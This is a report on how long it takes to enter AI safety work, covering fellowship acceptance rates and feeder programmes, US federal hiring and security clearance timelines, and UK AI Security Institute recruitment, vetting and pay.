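*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, last updated in September 2026, analyses rejection letters from 20 organisations and some later additions. Almost all the letters suggest reapplying, and almost half recommend BlueDot Impact, which is little use to someone who has already taken its courses. A few give no feedback. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, does better because it has seven versions of its letter, including ones for applicants who are too junior, overqualified or near misses.

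The same analysis sorts programmes into four levels: activities anyone can start this week (such as hackathons), introductory courses, supervised first projects, and the most competitive fellowships. The author admits that the levels are rough. SPAR, an unpaid, part-time programme, shares a level with ERA, a paid fellowship that may accept only about 1% of applicants.

### Courses, part-time projects and a bootcamp

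Introductory courses are the easiest to get into, and BlueDot's 2022 course turned away only about a quarter of its applicants. More advanced programmes accept far fewer people.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs beginners with experienced mentors for three months of remote work. Participants choose to work 5 to 20 hours a week, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, so a full round takes 65 to 260 hours. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects, some in governance, security and biosecurity.

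In autumn 2025 SPAR accepted roughly 18% of applicants. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept "well over 500" people. If each application came from a different person, the acceptance rate has fallen to around 10%.

Kairos has found about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff checked each match. The count is a conservative minimum. It covers all of Kairos's programmes, but Kairos doesn't say how many people took part in them. SPAR alone now takes more than 500 people a round, so 80 is probably a small share of the total, although the newest participants have had only months to find work.

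AI Safety Camp also puts beginners into project teams with a mentor. The teams work online for a few weeks without pay and write up their findings. Perhaps 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers, based on a survey and some tracking of alumni. The 36% that BlueDot found after its 2022 course isn't comparable, because it includes every kind of safety work.

ARENA is a five-week bootcamp in London that teaches the machine learning skills needed for safety research. It starts with a refresher on neural networks, then covers interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning and the testing of language models, and ends with a project. It received 571 applications for its May and June course, up from about 370 for the one before (ARENA, 2026). The report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another, so the acceptance rate was 5% or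 6%. Twelve of the 26 people who finished had a PhD or were working on one, and eight had already done some AI safety work or research.

Six of the 26 had full-time safety jobs lined up at the end, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a result of being at ARENA. Eight were applying for jobs, five planned to do so, and one was heading for a neighbouring field. ARENA ran this survey on the last day, so it's too early to judge the course by jobs. Participants thought they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the material alone, so by their own estimate the course saved them about a month. One said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

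A person can complete SPAR and ARENA without entering the field by either definition used here. SPAR doesn't pay its participants, and ARENA houses and trains them but doesn't employ them, so neither program counts as a first stipend or a first job.

### ERA, Pivotal and LASR Labs

Fellowships such as ERA, Pivotal and LASR Labs pay their fellows. Pivotal runs for nine weeks in London, and each of the roughly 25 fellows in a cohort works on a research project with an outside mentor. It usually accepts around 3% of applicants. Fellows with strong projects can get up to six more months of funding, and Pivotal approved about 90% of extensions in the last cohort. Its 129 alumni have gone on to places including the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, various think tanks and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which is another fellowship rather than a job.

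At LASR Labs, also in London, teams of three or four each write a research paper in 13 weeks. The next round pays £15,000 and covers food and flights. LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but doesn't say how many people that is, when it counted them or how many were doing PhDs. It describes the programme as a good fit for people who want to join a technical safety team within the next year, which implies that many participants will still be looking for a job when it ends.

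ERA has supported more than 200 fellows in technical and governance research. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of them and their employers, including RAND, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. These are selected successes, so they don't show what share of fellows found work. The list is also partly out of date, as it places Claire Dennis at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), while her profile on the same page lists Microsoft as her current employer.

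| Programme | Deadline to start | Deadline to end | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 5 weeks | 4 months | none |
| ARENA, May 2026 | 11 weeks | 3½ months | housing |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 8 weeks | just under 4 months | stipend |
| LASR Labs, January 2027 | 16 weeks | 6½ months | £15,000 |

The wait for one programme is short, but the waits add up for someone who takes two. Someone who applied to Pivotal by its deadline of 3 May 2026 received a first stipend from the end of June, eight weeks after the deadline, and finished on 28 August. If she then applied to LASR Labs by 20 September and got in, she would start on 11 January 2027 and finish on 9 April. Eleven months after applying to Pivotal, she would still have no job and would have spent more than four months between the two programmes without a stipend.

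### How many fellows do more than one

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed the public profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty (12.4%) had done one before and 72 (11.1%) had done one after, so about 13 must have done both.

| Fellowship | People | Did another before | Did another after |
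|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos (European policy) | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |

When people take several fellowships, ERA tends to come first and MATS last. One ERA fellow in five went on to another fellowship, compared with about one in fourteen at MATS. Clay found this surprising, since ERA is about as prestigious and competitive as most of the others. This may be partly because ERA also trains people for governance work. He counted 13 people who had done both ERA and GovAI, more than twice as many as had done both ERA and MATS.

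The figure for later fellowships is too low, because some of the 647 were still in their fellowships and couldn't yet have done another. Even so, most fellows did only one, and nearly nine in ten had done no earlier fellowship. The feeder programmes are therefore useful but not normally required. Among MATS's 218 people, Clay found 13 links with SPAR, nine with AI Safety Camp and seven with ARENA.

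Clay thinks a second fellowship is inefficient, but it could equally be that some people need six months of paid, supervised work to change career, while others need three. Like a MATS extension, a second fellowship delays the first job but not the first stipend.

The estimate that about 80% of fellows still work in AI safety comes from the same dataset. Clay produced it quickly in the summer of 2025, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted, without a formal definition of AI safety work. He asks readers to treat it as a rough indication. He also estimated that about 30 fellows (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Whether they count as successes depends on how AI safety work is defined.

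### How long repeated applications take

Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. ARENA and MATS (5.7% in summer 2026) are a little easier to get into. An applicant with a 4% chance each time is therefore about average, and how long she takes to get a place depends on how often she applies.

Suppose she makes six applications a year, and each one is independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. She fails each time with probability 0.96, so the chance that all six fail is 0.96 multiplied by itself six times, or 78%. The chance of at least one offer is the remaining 22%. In general:

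chance of an offer = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance per application and *n* is the number of applications.

| Chance per application | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 22% | 39% | 52% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 85% |
| 25% | 82% | 97% | 99% |

At a 4% acceptance rate, half of applicants still have no place after almost three years, whereas more than half have an offer within six months if the rate is 25%.

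Six applications a year is realistic. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag spent about 60 hours applying to seven programmes for 2025 and 2026, from 3 hours for an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI to 22 for MATS. But deadlines often coincide. Pivotal's summer 2026 round closed on the same day as the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships, so many people will apply to several programmes at once and then wait for months.

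The table is too optimistic when applicants' chances differ. Suppose 100 applicants have an average chance of 4%, with 20 strong applicants at 16% and the other 80 at 1%. After one year, 13 of the strong applicants and five of the others have a place, a total of 18 rather than the 22 expected if everyone had a 4% chance. After two years the total is 27 rather than 39. Most of the strong applicants get in early, so the average chance among those still trying falls to a little over 2% after the first year.

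An applicant's chances at different programmes are also not independent. Applicants send much the same CV, references and research ideas to every programme, and whatever put off one reviewer may put off the next. Some programmes also share material. For example, yeedrag could reuse a coding score and references from MATS when applying to Astra.

SPAR's figures give a rough test, because people can apply to several projects and mentors judge each application separately. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, applicants to one or two projects in autumn 2025 had a 13% chance of getting into any project, and applicants to between six and ten had a 33% chance. If everyone in the first group had sent two applications, and the outcomes were independent, someone who sent eight would have had a 43% chance. The real figure was 10 points lower, even though people who apply to more projects are probably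 keener. Extra applications help, but each seems to help less than the formula predicts.

Luck, however, makes programmes' decisions more independent of one another. The unpaid programme MARS rejected yeedrag in its second round and MATS made no offer, but ERA and Astra both did. SPAR also rejected yeedrag at first, and reversed its decision only after two mentors who had wanted to accept the application asked what had happened. A rejected applicant can therefore reasonably try elsewhere.

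Chances can also improve with practice, which may partly explain why returning applicants do better at MATS. Some had probably become better researchers or learned how to fill in the form, but people who hadn't improved may not have applied again. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, not how far they had got, so it can't separate these two explanations.

The claim that people enter research in one to two years therefore fits an applicant with around a 25% chance of acceptance each time she applies. She can expect an offer within about six months. The fellowship starts perhaps two months later and lasts three months, and she then has to look for a job, so she gets her first job about a year after her first application. An applicant with a 4% chance each time usually won't get a first stipend within two years.

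Looking only at people who got in hides this difference. People in the 4% group who got in within two years would typically have waited about a year, but 61% of the group would still be trying.

### Why employers don't take more beginners

One cause of the shortage of places is a lack of senior researchers to supervise junior ones, which money alone can't quickly fix. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them in technical safety, and many described this problem. Senior researchers can mentor only so many people before their mentoring gets worse, so employers choose people who need little supervision from the start. Some larger organisations had mentors to spare but couldn't get permission to add staff.

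Employers who can't risk a bad hire want evidence from someone they trust who has worked with the candidate. They consider this more informative than degrees, interviews or even publications, and a fellowship is one of the few ways a newcomer can get it. But fellowships also need experienced mentors. MATS has about 100 mentors for a cohort of about 120 fellows, and many of those mentors are the kind of senior researchers employers are short of.

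Teichman's interviewees disagreed about how long a trial should be. Some thought three months was too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Shorter trials would give more applicants who would otherwise be rejected a chance to show what they can do.

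AI tools may make things harder for beginners. Teichman's interviewees found that experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with good judgement about what to research. Ryan Kidd of MATS was more hopeful in his Cognitive Revolution interview, where he discussed how coding agents lower the engineering barrier to research. Both can be true, because beginners can use these tools to run experiments that used to need an engineer, but so can other applicants, and employers then choose on judgement.

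The interviews record impressions from organisations that MATS chose, and MATS has an interest in concluding that fellowships matter. The forecasts in them are also untested. When a reader asked how well MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that his team hadn't formally checked, though he thought its main categories of researcher were still sound.

Evidence from 2026 supports the idea that employers are highly selective. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. One organisation received 670 applications for a special projects post. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, for a job managing a small team. Posts stayed empty for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a post unfilled than risk the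 wrong hire. Most of these candidates weren't applying for research jobs, so a shortage of research mentors can't fully explain why they had trouble getting hired.

Kairos used to estimate that its best participants took one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. It attributes the change to a greater sense of urgency, with people leaving university or well-paid jobs to move into AI safety. The estimate applies only to the people Kairos considers most promising, perhaps the top tenth of SPAR, and Kairos hasn't published the data behind it. Staff may also consider people promising partly because they move quickly, which would make the estimate circular.

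Neither Teichman nor Kairos counts junior research jobs from year to year, so it is not yet known whether the expected decline has begun. A decline would hurt applicants who take longer to get a fellowship. Someone who began applying in late 2025 with a 4% chance each time has a 50% chance of getting a first fellowship by late 2028. That is within the two to five years in which Teichman's interviewees expect junior jobs to become scarcer.

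## The US federal civil service: from job posting to first day

A fellowship has a deadline and a start date, so applicants know how long they will wait. US federal agencies advertise jobs one at a time, when they have a vacancy and the money to fill it, so applicants can only estimate their wait from averages. Joel, an invented but ordinary candidate, is a 24-year-old American with a new master's degree in public policy, one summer internship and no full-time work experience. He wants a junior analyst job at the Department of Commerce, helping to write guidance on how companies test AI systems.

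### What the agency checks, and when

Before posting a job, a federal hiring manager needs a budget, an up-to-date job description and a grade for the job, which sets the pay. A chart of federal hiring by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy think tank, lists the usual delays. Agencies hesitate to hire while they are funded by stopgap laws, which Congress often passes because it has missed its own budget deadlines. It passed 47 of these between fiscal years 2010 and 2022, the longest lasting 176 days. Rewriting an outdated job description can add weeks or months.

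Most permanent federal jobs are in the competitive service, the part of the civil service that hires by open competition, and agencies can normally appoint only US citizens and nationals to it. This rule excludes many people in alignment research programs, since about half of MATS's fellows come from outside the United States. Some job postings also accept only current federal employees, so outside applicants have to look for those open to the public.

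Degrees and experience count next, through the grade. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar civil servants, has 15 grades, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, sets minimum qualifications for each. For administrative and policy jobs they are roughly these:

| Grade | Education that is enough alone | Experience that is enough alone |
|---|---|---|
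| GS-5 | bachelor's degree | three years of general work |
| GS-7 | bachelor's degree with high marks, or a year of graduate study | one year at the level of GS-5 |
| GS-9 | master's or law degree | one year at the level of GS-7 |
| GS-11 | PhD | one year at the level of GS-9 |
| GS-12 and above | generally none | one year at the next grade down |

Joel's master's degree qualifies him for GS-9. If the department advertises the AI post at GS-12, he is ineligible however good his thesis was, and so are most people with a new PhD. Leaders of AI safety organisations recommend one to three years of general policy experience, and at these grades something like it is a formal requirement. Experience outside government, such as a year at a think tank, can qualify if the agency accepts that the work was as demanding as a job at the next grade down.

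Joel then fills in a questionnaire that asks him to rate his own skills, and a human resources specialist checks his answers against his CV. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 90% of competitive job adverts open to the public used no other assessment. Neither step tests whether he knows anything about AI, and a modest applicant can lose out to one who claims to be an expert in every skill. The specialist sends a certificate, which is the list of eligible candidates, to the manager, who interviews some of them. In fiscal year 2024, 88% of hiring managers reported choosing someone from their list. Of those who didn't, 39% were dissatisfied with every candidate on it. Those candidates have to start again with another advert.

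MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans* describes the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) guidance for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Agencies must use a validated technical assessment, or an alternative OPM has approved, for every external hire. They must also make at least 60% of their external competitive-service hires from shared certificates, which are lists of candidates that one agency passes to others. If agencies meet that target, someone who applies once to the Department of Commerce could get an interview at the Department of Energy.

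The manager makes Joel a tentative offer, and after he accepts it the agency starts his background check. Every federal hire goes through one, but its depth depends on the job. He gives his fingerprints and fills in a long form about his past. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees this vetting, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that investigators sent back 2.9% of cases for missing or wrong information in April to June 2026, and that these took an average of 12.5 days each to sort out. Joel's degree no longer matters at this stage, but his citizenship matters again if the job needs a security clearance, because the government normally clears only citizens. Once the agency is satisfied, it makes an official offer and sets his first day.

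### The 101-day average and the 80-day target

Time-to-hire averaged 101 days across the government in fiscal year 2024, according to OPM data reported by MeriTalk. The Federation of American Scientists splits this into 55 days from the manager's request to hire until the candidate accepts an offer, and 46 days from then until the first day. The 46 days probably begin with the tentative offer and so include the background check, since few people need six weeks to start work after an official offer.

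Joel's own wait is a little shorter because the count starts with the hiring request, before he can apply. If the agency posts the job ten days after the request and he applies the same day, an average hire takes 91 days from his application. But the average leaves out any months his manager spent waiting for a budget, and it covers only vacancies that someone filled.

Agencies also don't always measure time-to-hire the same way. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, but its own inspector general found that in fiscal year 2024 it left some data out of its time-to-hire calculations and was inconsistent about when the hiring process began (Newhouse, 2026, *The watchdog gets watched*).

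In 2025 OPM told agencies to bring time-to-hire below 80 days, as part of a Merit Hiring Plan that President Trump had ordered on his first day back in office. Since 30 June 2025, OPM has required agencies to send it monthly progress reports. The 101-day figure predates the target, so it doesn't measure whether agencies have become faster since. OPM also publishes a dashboard of hiring times, but it covers only mission-critical occupations, a narrower group than the hires behind the 101-day figure. Any improvement since 2024 would be hard to interpret, because agencies hired far fewer people in 2025, mostly for jobs they considered urgent, and may have filled those faster.

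A successful federal application takes 101 days, about as long as a successful application to MATS, whose autumn 2026 fellows waited just under four months for their first stipend. Joel's wait would end in a first job.

### What a security clearance adds

Many policy jobs never involve classified information, but those that do usually require a Secret or Top Secret clearance. The agency collects the applicant's information, investigators check it, and officials then decide whether to grant the clearance, a stage called adjudication. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts most of the investigations.

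The official figures that make the process look fastest cover only the investigation. The January-to-March 2026 edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's average times at the end of March as 44 days for Secret cases and 57 for Top Secret ones, and calls this the fastest pace in over a decade. Both averages exclude the slowest 10% of cases. They also seem to describe only the end of the quarter, because the next edition gives 51 and 90 days for the same three months.

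In the next edition, the council began reporting all cases instead of only the fastest 90%, which had been the government's measure since 2004. It still includes the old measure for comparison. The report also sorts cases by the risk level of the job, with Secret clearances under moderate risk and Top Secret under high risk.

| Average days for the investigation alone | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
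|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk, fastest 90% | 51 | 49 |
| Moderate risk, all cases | 61 | 57 |
| High risk, fastest 90% | 90 | 67 |
| High risk, all cases | 108 | 82 |

Secret investigations got slightly faster by either method. The 44 days from March and the 57 days in the newer report come from different methods, so comparing them would wrongly suggest a slowdown of about 30%.

The council measures the whole process from the day an agency begins collecting the applicant's information to the day it records a decision. From January to March 2026, this took 85 days for moderate-risk national security jobs and 148 for high-risk ones, again leaving out the slowest 10%. The council projected 82 and 146 days for the following quarter. Both sets of figures are well below the 109 and 220 days that ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, had quoted from the previous report, but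 they are still about twice the council's targets of 40 and 75. The two stages other than investigation accounted for about one month of the January to March total at moderate risk and about two months at high risk.

Employees of defence contractors wait longer. ClearanceJobs puts the average for an initial clearance at 197 days for Secret and 243 for Top Secret, counting every case. The investigation took 59 days for Secret and 97 for Top Secret, while adjudication took 117 and 126, so most of the delay came after the investigation. Joel wouldn't be a contractor, and these figures shouldn't be added to the federal ones, but they show that investigation time can be a poor guide to the total wait.

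All of these figures may be inaccurate, because GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found significant problems with the reliability of the government's clearance data. A difference of a few days between two quarters may not reflect a real change, but a fall from 220 to 148 days is probably too large to be an error in the records.

Most new staff start work before the final vetting decision. An agency can make a preliminary determination after quick checks of forms, fingerprints and the most useful records, which lets a person start while the full investigation continues. In April to June 2026, preliminary determinations took 11 days for moderate-risk jobs and 24 for high-risk ones. About 80% of people going through vetting can start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. But only about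 half of agencies supplied data in the previous quarter, and the 80% includes people in jobs that need no clearance, so the share for Top Secret jobs may well be lower.

### Joel's total, with and without a clearance

If Joel needs no clearance, the average of 101 days is the best estimate. If he can't start until his clearance comes through, the time the whole clearance process takes replaces the 46 days between accepting the offer and starting work.

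| Joel's job | Request to accepted offer | Accepted offer to first day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average federal hire | 55 days | 46 days | 101 days |
| Secret clearance needed before he starts | 55 days | 85 days | 140 days |
| Top Secret clearance needed before he starts | 55 days | 148 days | 203 days |

The totals come to a little over three months, between four and five months, and almost seven months. They are rough because they combine hiring times from fiscal year 2024 with clearance times from 2026, and because the clearance averages exclude the slowest 10% of cases. Using DCSA's 44 and 57 days instead would give totals of 99 and 112 days, which could make it seem that a clearance adds almost no time.

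With a preliminary determination, Joel might start about as soon as anyone else, though he could do only unclassified work until his clearance arrived. The long waits mainly affect people whose jobs require classified information from the first day, as many intelligence jobs do. For an analyst writing public guidance on AI testing, the clearance is unlikely to be the reason hiring is slow.

### Getting in and moving up

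Some of the slowness people associate with government comes after the first day. Until OPM changed the rule in October 2026, most civil servants had to spend at least 52 weeks in a grade before promotion to the next one. Starting at GS-9, Joel would have needed at least three years to climb through GS-11 and GS-12 to GS-13, where he might lead work on a policy. (People in jobs like his usually skip GS-10.)

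OPM (2026) proposed abolishing the 52-week minimum in May, and announced the final rule on 19 October.

RedState's *Federal Personnel Office Shocks the System* (2026) quotes the rule's text, which keeps the qualification standards in place, so Joel would still need a year of work at the GS-9 level, or a PhD, to qualify for GS-11. The change helps people who accept a grade below the one they qualify for. Under the old rule, an engineer with six years in industry who joined at GS-9 would have had to wait a year for promotion, but her manager can now consider her much sooner.

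Promotion also depends on the work people get to do. Drawing on her time as a federal head of human resources, Tarquinii (2026) argues in *OPM is ending a promotion rule* that managers should watch who gets the assignments that make employees competitive. A junior analyst who never works on AI issues will struggle to qualify for a senior AI post, whether or not there is a minimum wait for promotion.

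### Hiring and entry programs since 2025

Graduates have had far fewer federal jobs to apply for since January 2025. The Trump administration froze hiring, and the Office of Personnel Management says agencies are hiring only for mission-critical roles during the freeze. A presidential order in February 2025 limited agencies to one hire for every four departures. According to Fortune (2026), about 122,000 people joined the federal workforce between January 2025 and January 2026, a fall of 55%, while about 387,000 left.

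OPM's director, Scott Kupor, claimed in November 2025 that the government had stayed under the limit of one hire for every four departures, with about 68,000 hires against 317,000 departures, or one for every 4.7, according to California Insider's *US Federal Workforce Numbers Drop to Lowest Level Since 2015*. Fortune's figures give one for every 3.2. GAO's figures for 22 large agencies, reproduced in beSpacific's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes*, give about one for every three, but they include temporary staff. On any of these counts, competition for the remaining vacancies has probably increased, which time-to-hire doesn't measure.

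The administration began to encourage hiring again in 2026, but agencies didn't always fill the jobs they had planned. By the end of 2025 the IRS had brought in only 50 of the roughly 2,200 people it expected to hire for the 2026 filing season, according to The Daily Record's *After slashing federal jobs, Trump administration ramps up hiring* (2026). The federal workforce shrank by another 42,000 during 2026 and in November was at its lowest since 1965, according to UA.News, which cites Fortune's figures.

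The Presidential Management Fellows Program, the entry program that suited Joel best, no longer exists. It placed people with recent graduate degrees, in any subject, in two-year federal posts that could become permanent. In February 2025 Trump ordered OPM to end it. OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Resources* now lists US Tech Force, the CyberCorps scholarships, Semester of Service and a general contact for early-career programs.

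Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, recruits engineers and other technical specialists for two-year government posts, many of them to help agencies adopt AI. By mid-November 2026 it had 500 engineers, about half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). At that pace, it would take most of another year to reach 1,000. Kupor says the program "is going really well". OPM has also looked for ways to speed up selection. CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* describes a trial in which AI agents ask Tech Force applicants standard questions and record the answers for hiring managers.

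Other programs for technical people have continued. The US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for early-career technologists, graduated its largest class yet in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). In March OPM opened an Early Career Talent Network, but it recruits for finance, human resources, engineering, project management and procurement. A software engineer who wants to work on AI in government has several programs to choose from, while a policy graduate without a privately funded placement mostly has to rely on ordinary job adverts.

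In its guidance for fiscal year 2027, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) set a target of at least 33% early-career workers among external hires and told agencies to include hiring plans for AI and other technical jobs. People under 30 make up about 7% of the federal workforce, compared with 23% of all US workers. OPM also finalised a rule, effective from 23 March 2026, that gives agencies more flexibility to appoint students to competitive-service jobs.

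In October OPM promoted a virtual "hire-palooza" for early-career candidates, but only people already in the federal hiring process could attend (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM touts 'hire-palooza' event for early-career employees*). A good-government group complained that OPM had released little information about it. The following month Kupor and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, urged students at Texas Christian University to consider federal careers, and Duffy told them that the government was begging people to come. Recruiting young people seems to have become hard, judging by the headline of Newhouse (2026), *OPM's federal hiring push runs up against young workers' waning interest*.

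Job security used to be one of the main attractions of federal work. In the first two months of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, 18 agencies dismissed more than 24,000 probationary workers, most of whom had been in their jobs for less than a year. Elizabeth Linos of the Harvard Kennedy School thinks the cuts and the instability may put young people off. Joel would be on probation too, so even after his 101 days he couldn't be sure how long the job would last.

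## The UK AI Security Institute: research jobs inside government

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a civil service with strict hiring rules, yet it recruits researchers much as an AI company does, so it is a good test of whether government hiring has to be slow. The British government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test leading AI models, some of them before release, and study ways to make them safer.

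### An exception to open competition

A 2010 Act requires British departments to recruit civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition", so they advertise each job publicly and judge all candidates by the same criteria. The Act lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this recruitment, make exceptions. The commission's *Exceptions* lists two permitted grounds, one of which, the needs of the civil service, easily covers a shortage of AI researchers. Stuart (2024), who heads the commission, told departments that an exception can first be approved for up to two years.

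Asking the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, to approve every recruit would bring back some of the delay, so the institute and the commission piloted "class approvals". Each one covers a whole group of appointments, and the department later reports who got the jobs. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the pilot as a success and reports that other organisations now use the same approach. As a safeguard, the commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

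The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) includes the institute's Head of Testing, on a 24-month temporary appointment, and its Head of Alignment. The list leaves out people whose names the government keeps confidential and includes secondments (loans of staff from other employers) even where there was an open competition, so it can't show how many of the institute's staff joined without one.

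Evidence that the exceptions save time comes mainly from people who worked at the institute. Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, said the process let it compete for specialists who are in demand worldwide. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser there, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that class approvals allow quicker hiring while keeping interviews and oversight. Both are well placed to know, but Leung was describing her own project, and neither gave a number of days.

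The exceptions offer less job security. A 2024 advert from the AI Safety Institute offered a loan, a secondment or a temporary contract of 12 to 24 months, and marked the post "not fair and open". Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* reproduces an advert that asked applicants to stay for at least 24 months. Joel's job at the US Department of Commerce would take longer to get than some fellowships but would have no planned end date.

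### Six stages and a background check

The institute's researchers go through more tests than most applicants for US federal jobs, who often face only a questionnaire about their own skills before the interview. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* describes a CV and short statement, one or two skills assessments, and two to four interviews. The assessments include technical interviews and take-home coding tests. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advert for researchers who try to break the safeguards on AI models, lists these stages:

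1. initial assessment
2. screening call
3. research interview
4. technical assessment
5. behavioural interview
6. final interview with senior leaders

The exception therefore mostly changes how the institute chooses people, and the institute still checks them thoroughly. Wallich thinks that standard civil service methods, such as name-blind recruitment and standardised panels, can miss unusual technical talent. Reviewers who don't know an applicant's name can't easily look up her papers or code, which are often the best evidence about a researcher.

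The institute doesn't give the number of days between application and start. If each of the six stages took a week and the successful applicant gave a month's notice, she would start about ten weeks after the deadline. With three months' notice, which is common in senior British jobs, she would start more than four months after it.

Graduates who join the ordinary civil service through the Fast Stream, its main leadership scheme, have a more predictable wait. They normally apply in the autumn and start the following autumn, so they wait roughly a year for a first job. The scheme usually lasts about three years, but this training is not part of the wait because members are paid employees from the first day.

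All of the institute's recruits must pass baseline vetting, including a criminal record check, before starting. The institute also strongly prefers people who are eligible for a Counter Terrorism Check, the next level up, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Ordinary Security Clearance also usually requires at least two years, and Developed Vetting, for the most sensitive work, usually requires ten.

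A researcher who moves to London for the job can therefore start work with the baseline check but may have to wait years before she can apply for a higher clearance, and a faster investigation would not shorten that wait. Wallich says that these rules can stop experts from sharing technical knowledge in classified meetings, which is part of why the government wants them.

Nationality rules restrict policy applicants more than researchers. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and will sponsor their visas. Applicants for other jobs must meet the ordinary civil service rules, for example by being a Commonwealth citizen or having settled status in the UK. A Brazilian with no connection to Britain could therefore get a research job there but normally couldn't apply for a policy job. The quickest way into this part of government is open mainly to people who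 can do technical research.

### Pay between Whitehall and Silicon Valley

The institute pays researchers a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which is simply part of their pay. The Misuse Red Team advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, gives these figures:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
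| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance adds about 60% to 100% to the base salary. It exists because these jobs sit outside the pay framework for the civil service's other digital specialists. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, an advert for a senior management post, lists a salary of £81,000 to £117,800. A level 4 researcher starts above the bottom of that range, and a level 6 researcher earns more than the top.

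The pension is less generous than the salaries suggest, because the employer contributes 28.97% of base salary only. At level 4 the contribution is about £13,700 a year. *Research Scientist*, a 2026 advert from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists a salary of £85,000 and a contribution of £24,624, which is 28.97% of the whole salary. Two researchers on £85,000 could therefore have pension contributions almost £11,000 a year apart.

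Even the top of the scale is far below what AI companies pay. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute finds recruiting a challenge and that many of its staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars. It converts the £145,000 maximum for everyone except senior leaders to about $195,000. An Anthropic fellow on $3,850 a week earns the equivalent of about $200,000 a year, before any job offer from the company. The allowance closes most of the pay gap for people who would otherwise work at a university or a nonprofit, but very little of it for people with an offer from a leading AI company.

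### Who gets in, and how long they stay

The institute employed around 250 people when it advertised the deputy director's post. More than 100 of its staff are technical, according to AI Directory's *UK AI Security Institute model for government AI testing*, a weak source that repeats the institute's own description. The two figures may come from different dates, but together they suggest that around 40% of staff did technical work. The rest include policy analysts, managers and people who run the organisation.

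MATS, ERA, Pivotal and Constellation all name the institute among the employers of their former fellows, but none says how many work there. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advert for its Model Transparency team, lists "the MATS program or similar" among the useful but optional signals for research scientists. All applicants must show a record of good work, which can consist of blog posts or papers, and research scientists also need hands-on experience of research with language models.

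The Misuse Red Team wanted peer-reviewed publications in leading machine learning venues, although it was open to junior researchers and described its criteria as examples. Someone with no research record would probably need a fellowship first. If a MATS fellow from the autumn 2026 cohort applied to the institute on the programme's last day, 4 December, and hiring took ten weeks, she would start her first job in mid-February 2027, about eight months after applying to MATS. That would be quicker than most career paths in the one-to-two-year estimate.

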